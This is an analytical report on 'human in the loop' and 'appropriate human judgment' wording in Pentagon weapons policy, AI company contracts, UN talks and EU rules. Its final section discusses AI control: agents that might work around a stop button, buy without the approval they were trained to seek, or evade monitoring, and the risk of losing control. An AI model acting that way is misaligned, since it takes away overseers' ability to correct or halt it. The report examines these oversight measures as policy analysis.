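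An example in Providence shows how one weapon can support both descriptions. A fighter pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the interception.

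Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April 2026 that humans are kept in the loop when AI is involved in military decisions, according to PBS. He could have meant a general who approves a campaign, an analyst who checks a target list or a gunner who approves a shot. To find out which, a senator should ask what decision the person makes and what rank they hold.

Changing the vocabulary doesn't always help. In a Senate hearing quoted by Senator Mark Kelly's office, a Pentagon witness answered a question about humans in the loop by saying that every weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. That is true, but it leaves open who selects the target. Kelly replied that the law might not be clear on the issue.

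### Why the errors persist and what they cost

According to the Providence article, Pentagon officials have reassured audiences at many panels by telling them that having a "human in the loop" is policy. They can say this without lying because some human decision precedes almost any use of force. The speaker can have one decision in mind while the audience pictures another. "Appropriate" has no definition, so listeners supply their own, and reporters repeat what senior officers tell them.

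Some critics think vagueness is also useful to the government. In his June 2026 memorandum on military AI, Trump promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". That may explain why officials are slow to correct the public, but it does not explain Pelini's mistake, which restricted his own side.

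Developers who misunderstand the policy may leave out functions it allows. Horowitz argues that the myths create "imaginary — and then real — barriers", because programme staff avoid autonomy out of fear of the bureaucracy. Pelini's office is good evidence that the misunderstanding reached people who set requirements for weapons. The number of projects it delayed is unknown, and neither Horowitz nor Allen gives a count. Allen reported in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried to get a weapon through senior review. He took this as proof of how demanding the review was, but another possible explanation is that staff thought such weapons were banned.

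Voters who believe that someone approves every attack are trusting a safeguard that does not exist, and they have little reason to ask how large an area a drone may search or whether anyone can recall it.

The same belief can mislead people about legislation. Small Wars Journal reported that Kelly's amendment would codify the directive and block "the elimination of human involvement in the 'kill chain'". Putting "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would make the standard harder to repeal but would still not require a person to approve each attack. The Senate committee's draft goes further than the directive. According to Liang, it would require weapons to allow human supervision and include methods for intervention or termination. That is closer to having a human on the loop, and a missile that nobody can call back might not satisfy it. The House committee's version has less detail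 and leaves more to the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Loose wording became a commercial problem after 9 January 2026, when Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks, wanted to keep exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

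On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He did not reject them in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted. He also wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the two exceptions had not obstructed the department's use of Claude so far.

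Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's case in a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He is one of the officials who must join in the first senior approval of an autonomous weapon. He described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might not be able to spot by eye, and asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but he could not predict every use for the next 20 years and did not want to negotiate each one. He also recalled worrying that a guardrail or a refusal might cut off the software during a fight, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

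Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If an operator supervises Michael's laser and can stop it, the directive classes it as an autonomous weapon, but probably exempts it from senior review because it defends a base against drones. Amodei's exception, as he worded it, would not seem to cover such a laser, because the laser does not take humans out of the loop "entirely". In an interview in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz called Anthropic's doubts about reliability reasonable but complained that nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons". He added that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build such weapons with large language models.

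Clearer terms would not have settled the rest of the disagreement. Michael wanted the government to decide, within the law, when a model was fit for a weapon, while Anthropic wanted a contract that kept its model out of such weapons until the model was reliable enough. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses well, but a military that depends on the model has good reason to fear restrictions it cannot lift in an emergency.

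The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two parallel lawsuits, which were still under way in June 2026 (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

### What OpenAI's contract excludes

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published extracts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and has a narrower prohibition: it bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy requires human control".

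Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* summarises the contract as prohibiting "autonomous weapons without human control", but this leaves out a condition. The contract prohibits such weapons only where some law, regulation or policy requires human control.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks in a set area for 30 minutes. An operator launches it, and an onboard AI model picks and attacks the tanks without a radio link. The drone needs senior review, but under Horowitz's interpretation the commander and operator have already exercised the judgment that the directive requires. The directive does not require anyone to control the choice of each tank. It defines a weapon as semi-autonomous only if a person keeps control of target selection; otherwise, the weapon counts as autonomous. If "human control" means control of the weapon or the attack, the directive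 does not trigger the clause, and the contract does not bar the drone on that ground.

Other rules could still trigger the clause. It would apply to nuclear decisions covered by the 2022 promise and to any operation whose rules of engagement require an operator to approve each target. It might also apply when a drone reaches the limit of its area or time and needs operator input to continue. A second part of the clause bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval, so it could not replace the officials who conduct senior review, for example. These exclusions matter, but together they cover much less than the red line does.

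OpenAI could reply that "human control" was meant to include human judgment. The clause would then cover every weapon under the directive, and its effect would depend on the word "independently". If "independently" means that the model picks the targets, the contract bans the tank-hunting drone and matches the red line. If it means that no commander has exercised judgment, the contract only repeats existing policy. The Pentagon would have reason to resist the stricter reading, since the US government has long opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for implying too much supervision.

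*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the clause and also challenges another of OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that use of its systems must meet today's standards even if the Pentagon changes its policy. Howard and Versweyveld answer that "lawful" ordinarily means lawful at the time of use. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which involved savings banks whose contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes". Congress later withdrew accounting treatment that regulators had promised the banks. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Supreme Court held that the contracts required the banks to obey the new law, and the remaining question was whether the government owed damages.

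That precedent is about Congress, and it would not prevent a contract from copying a Pentagon policy into its own terms. But the published extract doesn't do this for human control. Its autonomous-weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears only in a separate sentence about testing. Even fixing the 2023 version in the contract would add little, because that directive does not require human control of each attack.

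The testing sentence also paraphrases the directive imperfectly. It refers to tests that "ensure" systems perform as intended, whereas the 2023 directive requires tests, training and doctrine that provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

Besides relying on the clause, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and says it can check independently whether anyone crosses its red lines. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Horowitz finds this argument fairly persuasive, because an autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link. The tank-hunting drone could not use a cloud model once it lost its link. The argument is weaker for a fixed gun wired to a base's network, which could in principle receive its targets from a remote model with no person in between. A cloud model could also help plan attacks,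 which this red line does not cover.

The company also says cleared OpenAI staff will be "in the loop". It describes engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems, but it does not say that these staff approve individual uses or can halt one in progress.

Google's agreement instead says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to The Jerusalem Post. This wording does not depend on another policy requiring control, but it again leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Decoder cites Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who notes that such oversight need not put a person between target identification and the order to fire. The Decoder adds that "should not" expresses disapproval without making the use a breach of contract. Google told Axios that it remained committed to the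 principle (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

The wordings give different answers for the tank-hunting drone:

| Wording | Would it bar the drone? |
|---|---|
| Amodei's exception for fully autonomous weapons | Probably, although the Pentagon could argue that the people who authorised and launched it were in the loop |
| OpenAI's public red line | Yes |
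| OpenAI's contract clause | Only if another rule requires human control, or if "human control" includes judgment and "independently" covers a model that picks targets |
| Google's contract, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post | Unclear; it depends on whether limits set before launch are "appropriate" oversight and control, and "should not" may be unenforceable |

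## Deciding whether a weapon's use meets the "appropriate" standard

The Pentagon directive and Google's contract both depend on the word "appropriate", but neither defines it. The US government explained the word in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper cites the 2012 directive, but it is still a good guide to the current standard because the 2023 revision kept the main clause unchanged.

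### The 2018 explanation

The US delegation called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ across weapons, domains (such as air and land), types of warfare, operational contexts, and even the functions of one weapon. For example, a computer might track incoming missiles while a person decides when to switch the defences on.

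Sometimes the appropriate level of human involvement is low. The delegation's examples were the defensive systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It expected more such cases as autonomous functions improve. The appropriate level can therefore fall over the years without any change to the directive.

Two requirements stay the same for every weapon. The commander must make the judgments the law of war requires, including whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The people who decide to use force also remain responsible for it, however much the weapon does by itself.

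The delegation distinguished judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but approve each recommended strike by reflex, and so exercise "little, if any, judgment". Conversely, one US Air Force system does what the pilot would want by taking control of an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, then returns control once the danger has passed.

According to the delegation, the Pentagon deliberately permitted weapons that make programmed "decisions" about targets. People can do much of the work of distinguishing military from civilian targets beforehand. They might confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews shell an area, or equip it to detect a signal that only military equipment emits. The US government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also lists the use of autonomous functions to attack specific targets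 that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. Under the US interpretation, a person can exercise enough judgment without knowing which vehicle or aircraft the weapon will hit.

That judgment can go out of date. The 2018 paper notes that even an attack on an authorised target may be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after authorisation, for instance because the two sides agree a ceasefire. An assessor can therefore ask which facts the commander relied on, how long they were likely to stay true, and what the weapon would do if they changed.

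### Applying the standard to four weapons

Horowitz defends the flexible standard with four cases. He names who decides in the first three but does not specify every limit on the weapon or every way to stop it, so parts of this table are inferences from his descriptions.

| Weapon | Who decided | What people fixed in advance | What the machine settles | Last moment to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
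| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | A commander authorised it to protect the ship; an operator switched the mode | The ship to defend and the kinds of threat to engage | Which incoming object to shoot at, and when | During the engagement, if the operator can switch the mode off in time |
| Missile that nobody can recall | A commander authorised force; an operator launched it | Where to launch it and what its software recognises as a target | Which object matches, and how to reach it | Launch |
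| Autonomous aircraft sent against bombers | A commander authorised force and chose the aircraft for the mission | The mission orders and the type of target | Which aircraft are enemy bombers, and when to fire at each | Before each shot if a radio link works; otherwise the start of the mission |
| Autonomous tank | Not specified; Horowitz expects a large degree of human oversight | A narrow mission | Depends on the mission | Possibly each shot |

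The Phalanx is the easiest case. It defends one ship at close range, and its operator is on board. Horowitz notes that the Navy has used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Switching to automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track meets the standard, because the operator has a good reason to give up control. If a crew left the same gun in automatic mode all day in a crowded strait because nobody wanted to watch the screen, that reason would be gone, and the use probably would not meet the standard.

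Horowitz argues that his hypothetical missile differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker, the part that finds the target. The comparison is fair if the pilot has already identified a particular hostile aircraft, as in Providence's AMRAAM example. It is less convincing if the pilot fires towards an area where enemy aircraft are likely to be, because the missile then makes the first identification. In the first case, an assessor should ask for evidence of how the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile. In the second, the assessor should ask for evidence of how often the software mistakes one kind of aircraft for another, and what else might be flying there. The lack of a recall function matters less for a one-minute flight than for a one-hour search, because less can change in a minute.

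The autonomous aircraft is a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. These drones fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot oversees their use of force. In Horowitz's scenario, the drones fire missiles at enemy bombers as soon as they identify them. He attributes the human judgment entirely to the commander who approved the mission, so one decision may cover many attacks over several hours.

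The choice of target makes this easier to defend. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that become targets because of how someone uses them. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be purely civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it. A bomber doesn't change in that way, but some military aircraft share an airframe with airliners, so the commander would still need test results on whether the weapon confuses the two. With those results, and with limits on area and time, the mission could meet the US standard. An order to attack any bomber anywhere until further notice would be much harder to defend.

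An autonomous tank would face civilians, wounded soldiers, people trying to surrender and burnt-out vehicles. Horowitz thinks it is probably one of the hardest weapons to build and test, and he expects it to have close human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI advances substantially. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, so the same tank might need less supervision in an empty desert than in a town. His answer also depends on the technology of May 2025, when he was writing, so an assessor should check a later tank's test results before applying it to that tank.

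In every case Horowitz examines in detail, an accountable person authorises the force. He defines appropriate judgment as requiring an "informed human decision" before the use of force. "Informed" is the more demanding part, because it is easy to show that a commander signed an order but harder to show that the commander knew how the weapon would behave.

### The dispute over vagueness

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. They also object that officials can waive senior review in urgent cases. A waiver removes the main occasion on which senior officials must decide what the standard means for a particular weapon.

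The two organisations found that the 2023 edits also loosened the text in another respect. The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The current definition covers force "against" them. If a weapon hits the right vehicle but also damages a water plant next to it, the old definition could have covered the damage to the plant, but the new one may not. A Pentagon official told the organisations that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything the weapon targets that it was not designed to target. The law of war limits damage to civilians under either wording.

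Soon after the 2018 paper's release, the *CCW Report* from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will had criticized it on different grounds, objecting that the US government assumed its weapons would carry out the commander's wishes even without human control over targeting or attack. The US case does depend on that assumption, because if a weapon behaves unpredictably, the commander's decision to use it is not a judgment about what it will actually do.

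Defenders of the standard reply that a single fixed level of human judgment would not work for some weapons already in service. For example, requiring a person to approve each target would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode just when a ship most needs it. The United States also argues that new international standards for human-machine interaction could become obsolete soon after states agree on them.

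This is a good argument against one level for every weapon, but not against separate minimums for different kinds of weapon. The Pentagon could, for example, set a maximum response time for the off switch of a base-defence gun and a maximum search time for a drone that has lost its radio link, and revise both as technology improves.

Defenders also say that law, testing and accountable command give "appropriate" its meaning. The legal part of this reply is partly convincing. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects well enough to judge the likely harm to civilians cannot make the judgment that the law requires, so using the weapon would also fail the directive's standard. But Horowitz himself describes the directive's requirements as ones that all weapons already have to meet. If the law supplies all of the word's meaning, the human-judgment clause adds little to the law. The clause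 seems to add most at the design stage, because it requires engineers to build in opportunities for judgment years before a commander has to apply the law to an attack.

Accountability does less to define what counts as "appropriate". The US government holds that using an autonomous weapon leaves no gap in responsibility, because machines are not "intervening moral agents". Some states disagree and want new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert talks, told Reuters in remarks carried by ThePrint. Even if the US view is correct, a person can be accountable for an attack without having known enough beforehand. A commander who releases 40 drones after reading a one-page summary is as accountable as one who has studied the test results.

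The critics, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control" and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate". But they also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which is a clearer rule because an inspector could check compliance by examining what a weapon's software is built to recognise. Horowitz's view of the facts is close to theirs. He finds it much easier to imagine proving that a weapon can recognise ships or planes than proving that it can decide whether a particular person is a combatant. They differ on whether that difficulty calls for a ban or a demanding review.

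### Uses that would clearly fail

The critics would be right that the standard is empty if no conceivable use could fail it. The US government's own example of missing judgment is an operator who approves strikes by reflex, but even that may not breach the directive. A commander may already have exercised the necessary judgment, and the directive requires the design to allow judgment, not guarantee it. A design would fail the standard if it relied on the operator to catch mistakes but sent 30 recommendations a minute with no supporting evidence, because no operator could do more than approve them.

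Other uses fail more clearly:

- **Nobody authorised the force.** A unit's orders expire, but it leaves an automatic gun switched on, and the gun attacks a vehicle.
- **The commander did not know what the weapon would attack.** A software update adds lorries to the targets of a drone that used to hunt only radars, and nobody tells the unit.
- **The weapon has no effective limits.** A drone with orders to search for 30 minutes continues for two hours without new operator input.
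- **The commander knew that the facts would change.** A ceasefire starts at noon. At ten to twelve, the commander launches a drone that will hunt for an hour and that nobody can recall.

The standard therefore rules out particular ways of using or designing a weapon, so the claim that it excludes nothing is too strong. A highly autonomous weapon can still meet it if the people in charge have authority, knowledge and workable limits.

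The critics' argument is stronger for the cases in between, such as a commander sending drones that tested well to look for tanks across a whole province for three days. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the length of the search, the number of drones or the error rate was appropriate, and neither could use the directive or the 2018 paper to show that the other was wrong.

### Review decisions that outsiders cannot see

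Other legal terms are just as vague at first. "Reasonable care", for example, sets no numerical threshold, but courts have applied it to thousands of accidents and published their reasons. Senior review could develop the meaning of "appropriate" in the same way if outsiders could read the decisions.

The public can't read the senior reviews of weapons under the Pentagon's directive, and for years there may have been none. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required senior review of any weapon. The Congressional Research Service also knew of none that year. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons might need review, but declined to discuss individual systems.

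The Pentagon has a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how long a drone searches or what its software recognises could hide from it. But the department could still publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers each year without naming a weapon. A short description of a refused design would be particularly useful, because it would show what officials think falls short of appropriate human judgment. The reports and waiver notices sent to Congress do not help a buyer, journalist or foreign government judge a public claim.

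Until the Pentagon publishes more, outsiders can take a passed senior review as evidence that a few officials were satisfied, but they can't tell what level of judgment satisfied them. Some US weapons may get no such review, because the directive applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

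### The wording in the UN talks

States have tried to agree on their own wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members usually decide by consensus. The treaty's expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its December 2025 draft (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2025). The phrase combined the flexible standard of judgment that the US prefers with the word "control", which campaigners and many states prefer.

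The July 2026 draft was more specific than the US directive in some ways. According to the ICRC, the draft listed four practical measures for exercising human judgement and control, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature.

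The text became weaker on 4 September, the last day of the expert talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Tan's (2026) Xinhua summary of the same investigation, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, says they also removed requirements for weapons to operate predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. Each of the two countries brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

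According to Tan, the Post found provisions in the 2023 Pentagon directive similar to those in the UN rule. The two are similar on reliability and ethics, which the Pentagon's AI principles cover, but the UN rule would have gone beyond US policy on target review by putting a human in the loop.

The states then adopted a report by consensus. In the UN's automatic transcripts, speakers refer to its requirement as "control and human judgment". If the official text has the same word order, "human" may describe only the judgment, which would leave more room for a machine to exercise the control. Some states think they accepted very little. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person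 had authorised earlier, which is close to Horowitz's reading of the directive.

A state can use the word "control" without supporting closer supervision. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. Russia's "control" is therefore at least as flexible as the US government's "appropriate". Austria said at the same meeting that the agreed text was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

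The UN report classifies weapons more strictly than the directive does. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair put on record that the designers' purpose is irrelevant, whereas the Pentagon can call a weapon semi-autonomous because of what its developers intend it to do. The two texts are closer on groups of targets. The chair explained that a "specific group" means one chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation, and not a general class from which the weapon chooses.

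Aurel Sari argues in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the UN wording's reference to weapons and technological components "operating together" could cover a changing network of sensors and analysis software. States would then have to work out which parts of the network count as the weapon. The same question arises for targeting software under the US directive.

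Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report incomplete but sufficient as a basis for treaty negotiations. The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority in favour of binding rules, but under consensus rules one objection can block a decision.

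In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate was weakened. The original proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold says that Russia refused the word "negotiate", and that Russia and the United States both weakened the text more broadly. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames opposition from both countries.

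The talks will continue, but they have not produced a binding definition of human judgment or control that an assessor could use in place of the Pentagon's. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to pursue rules outside the convention.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions for US weapons through the annual defence bill. Legislators were still working on the bill at the start of December 2026, and the proposals on autonomous weapons had not become law.

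The drafting of Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would determine how firmly it fixes the directive's standard in statute. If the final law copies the human-judgment clause, only Congress can change that clause. If the law merely requires weapons to comply with "the directive", the Pentagon might still alter the standard by reissuing the document. Either way, "appropriate" would remain as vague as it is now unless Congress also defined it.

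The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft requires human supervision and a way to intervene or terminate, and the four weapons also show how much depends on that wording. The Phalanx would probably comply, since its operator can watch it and switch modes. The autonomous aircraft would comply as long as its radio link worked. If the link failed, compliance might depend on whether an automatic return to base after a set time counted as a way to terminate. A tank under the close oversight Horowitz expects should comply with little difficulty.

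The missile that nobody can recall is the hardest of the four to fit under the Senate draft. If a person must be able to intervene after launch, the missile fails, and some fire-and-forget missiles already in service might fail too unless the law exempts them. If a built-in self-destruct timer is enough, the missile could pass even though nobody can stop it from hitting the wrong aircraft before the timer runs out.

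## Reading what frontier-AI oversight commitments promise

The Pentagon directive does not bind civilian companies, so anyone judging an AI company's claim of "human oversight" must read other texts, mainly European Union law, a voluntary EU code, two American state laws and the companies' own safety policies. The human duties in these texts range from having two people check a decision before anyone acts on it, under one rule, to only reporting damage after it has happened, under several others.

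### Five kinds of promise

Almost every oversight commitment for frontier AI belongs to one of five kinds. The examples use an agent that maintains a business's software.

1. Approval before an action: the agent cannot delete a database until an engineer agrees.
2. Live monitoring with power to stop: the agent works by itself while an engineer watches and can halt it.
3. Review before release or internal use: the developer of the model studies its risks and decides whether customers or its own staff may use it.
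4. Reporting after an incident: the developer tells a regulator that the agent has caused serious harm.
5. Training the model not to resist oversight: the developer trains the model to accept correction and shutdown.

Only approval and live monitoring let a person see a particular action in time to prevent it. Approval puts a human in the loop, and live monitoring puts one on the loop. Review before release resembles the Pentagon's senior review of a weapon, because it covers the whole model and may happen months before a customer gives the agent a task.

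A training promise covers only the model's behaviour. If the training works, the agent stops when someone tells it to, but nobody has promised to watch the agent, notice a problem or send the command. If the business's engineers all stayed at home for a week while the agent kept working, the business would break a promise of live monitoring on the first morning, but the developer would keep its training promise all week. The training is still valuable, because a stop button is little use if the agent works around it.

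Some promises that an AI system will seek approval describe only how the model was trained. For example, a company may advertise that its agent asks before it spends money. The customer is in the loop if the payment system rejects every purchase the customer hasn't clicked to approve. But if the developer has only trained the model to ask, the agent may sometimes buy without asking. An assessor should find out which part of the system makes the agent wait for approval.

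### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed description of what an overseer must be able to do. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Paragraph 1.2.a of the Pentagon directive also imposes a duty on design, but Horowitz reads the directive as allowing a commander to exercise all the required judgment before launch, whereas Article 14 requires that oversight be possible while the system is running.

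The people assigned to oversee the system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
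- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These are abilities, and the law does not specify how often anyone must use them. A bank could give its staff a working override for an AI system that scores loan applicants, and the staff could look at one score in a thousand. Article 14 sets no minimum share of scores to review. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify how many people or how much time they must spend.

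The "safe state" condition matters for software agents because an immediate halt can cause damage. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it partway could leave some records in neither. The provider has to work out beforehand where the agent can stop safely, and Article 14 sets no limit on how long the agent may take to get there. The power to "reverse" an output is also limited, since an overseer can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file once the agent has sent it.

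Paragraph 5 is the clearest human-in-the-loop rule in the civilian texts. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. A deployer may not act on a match unless "at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. If a football stadium's system matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, two people must each confirm the match before a steward turns the visitor away.

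The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these uses, a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the two checkers to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system. To judge whether they work "separately", an assessor should therefore ask whether the second checker sees the first one's answer before giving their own.

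Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly AI systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. Article 14 generally applies to an agent when it ranks job applicants but not when it maintains a company's website.

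The provider's stated purpose can decide whether a system is covered. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a safety function must be an intended purpose that the provider determines. The recital excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or "service efficiency". The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category has the same weakness, because it depends on what the developers intended.

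None of these duties applies yet, because the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these fixed dates replaced a mechanism that would have tied the delay to readiness. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only after "significant changes" in its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

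A company that claims in December 2026 to comply with Article 14 is describing preparation or voluntary practice. It may meet all of the article's requirements, but no authority can yet penalise it if it doesn't. The Act's duty to train staff already applies, though the amendment softened it. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of "AI literacy" among the people who operate their systems, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

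### The EU code of practice

The texts that apply to frontier models themselves focus less on watching actions. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary. Companies can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for such models, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

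The code's central promise is in Measure 4.2, under which signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must take appropriate steps (such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model), add safeguards and assess it again. The code defines "use" to include use by the signatory, so a company cannot avoid the review by keeping a model for its own staff.

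The company makes this determination about its own model, using risk levels it wrote. The code requires those levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached, and the company must add a safety margin for errors in its tests. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version first.

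Live monitoring has a much smaller place in the code. The code lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as an example of a safeguard, but software can do both without a person. It also lists "level of human oversight" among the possible sources of risk, so signatories must consider it when assessing a model, but the code does not require any particular level. Signatories must also assess and reduce the risk of losing control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This commitment comes close to promising that a shutdown will work, but it does not guarantee this or require anyone to be on duty to order the shutdown.

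The code also uses "oversight" to mean supervising a company's risk procedures. Measure 8.1 asks signatories to assign this "systemic risk oversight", for instance to a board committee. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories must "clearly assign oversight, ownership, monitoring, and assurance roles", which a hurried reader could take to mean that someone watches the model. One way to satisfy the measure is to appoint a senior executive to monitor risk who does not also run research or product development.

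Unlike the Pentagon directive, the code defines "appropriate". A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, follows the state of the art, or goes beyond them. The definition contains no number, but outsiders can compare a provider's measures with best practice and the state of the art. If most providers test whether their models can evade monitoring and one does not, that provider has to explain why its approach is adequate. This comparison is weaker when practice is poor across the industry. The details are also still developing. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 meeting where signatories and the AI Office discussed how to implement specific measures.

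### California and New York

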